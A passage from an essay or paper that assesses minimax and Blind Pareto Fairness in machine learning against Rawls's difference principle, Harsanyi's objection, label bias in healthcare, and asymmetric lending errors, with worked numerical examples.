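Martinez and colleagues link minimax fairness to Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The comparison is right in one respect. As *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) explains, the principle concerns how well off the least advantaged are in absolute terms, not how far they are behind others. Wang and colleagues' survey of fairness with incomplete demographics instead defines Rawlsian fairness as the smallest variance between groups' average benefits. That definition would favour the lender's equal-risk classifier, which leaves both groups worse off than they need to be.

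The comparison is much weaker for what Rawls wanted to distribute. His principle covers primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, and he identifies the least advantaged by their lasting social position. BPF's worst-off are the people whose labels a model predicts badly. In the Adult dataset, nearly half of them were White people with high incomes, whom Rawls would count among the most advantaged.

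Rawls also ranked fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, so a lower risk for the worst-off could not justify closing off jobs or education to some people. He meant his principles for the basic structure of society, its main institutions taken together. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) treats it as an open question whether such principles can justify a fairness measure for a single system. A forum post, *Towards Just AI Systems*, argues that maximising the minimum within one system can lower the minimum for society. For example, a lender with a fixed approval threshold might refuse everyone once BPF has lowered its predictions. This would probably hurt the poorest applicants most, because they have the fewest other sources of credit.

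Even on its own terms, minimax over groups is only partly Rawlsian. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that it prioritizes the worst-off group but adds up gains and losses within each group. For example, when 20% of the population have label 1, most people in BPF's worst-off half have label 0, and BPF raises their loss to lower the loss of those with label 1. A smaller ρ would give individuals more priority, but it soon leads to the uniform classifier.

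The economist John Harsanyi rejected the maximin rule. He argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement with the highest expected welfare. If lower loss means higher welfare, they would choose ordinary training, which minimizes average loss. Rawls did not recommend maximin for every uncertain choice. He defended it for a single, irrevocable choice in which the probabilities are unknown and some outcomes are intolerable, whereas a lender can revise its choice of model by retraining the next year.

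Defenders of BPF can drop the appeal to Rawls and keep the method. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) bases maximin on the decision-maker's uncertainty, and BPF's designer does not know which groups matter. On this view, BPF is a form of insurance. This is a better justification, but it leaves open whether the protection is worth the added expected loss. In the case of two identical groups, BPF raises everyone's expected loss to protect against divisions of the population that nobody may have any reason to expect.

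### Whether a lower error is a benefit

All the guarantees above assume that people are better off when a model predicts their label more accurately. Martinez and colleagues limited their work on named groups to problems in which discrimination has not affected the labels. That assumption is least plausible in many of the settings where people worry about fairness. In *Health Care Bias Is Dangerous but So Are Fairness Algorithms*, Mittelstadt and Russell describe a system for prioritising patients that used the cost of their care as a measure of illness. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and therefore lower costs.

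No condition on risk can detect bias in the labels. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups need extra care. Of the patients who need it, all in the first group have received expensive treatment, but only three in five in the second have. A model that predicts expensive treatment perfectly has zero risk for every group, so it is minimax, equal and efficient for every partition. A hospital that allocated extra care using this model would overlook two fifths of the patients in the second group who need it.

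Defenders can reply that the hospital should replace the label, for instance with a direct measure of illness, and then apply BPF. This is the best solution where such a measure exists. Where it does not, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* recommends "bias transforming" metrics, which a model cannot satisfy merely by reproducing past decisions. One such metric requires the model to select equal shares of two groups. These metrics need group labels and a judgement about what outcomes would have been without discrimination, neither of which BPF's designer has.

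Even with accurate labels, reducing a group's prediction loss may not help its members, because the two kinds of mistake affect people differently. Wrongly refusing an applicant denies them a loan they would have repaid, while wrongly approving one loses the lender money and may leave the borrower in debt. The Brier score treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, so in the lender example BPF gives priority to the defaulters, whose probability of repayment the lender overestimated. It lowers their prediction loss by reducing everyone's predicted probability of repayment from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives the defaulters a lower credit score. Some of them may be better off without the loan, but few people would describe this as help for the worst-off applicants.

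*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Leben, treats error rates across groups as something to distribute and sets out rival moral principles for distributing them, based on considerations such as desert, consent and consequences. A designer has to choose between such principles before deciding how much each mistake should count. Defenders of BPF can accept this, since the method also works with the weighted cross-entropy that Martinez and colleagues suggest. If the lender triples the weight on applicants who repay, BPF with ρ = 0.5 gives everyone a repayment probability of 0.82 instead of 0.60, and a lender with a threshold of 0.7 approves them all.

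The weights change the prediction but not which applicants BPF classifies as worst off. At a prediction of 0.82, an applicant who defaults has a loss of 1.70, while one who repays has a loss of 0.60 even after the weight triples it. The adversary therefore still puts every defaulter in the worst group, even though they all received loans.
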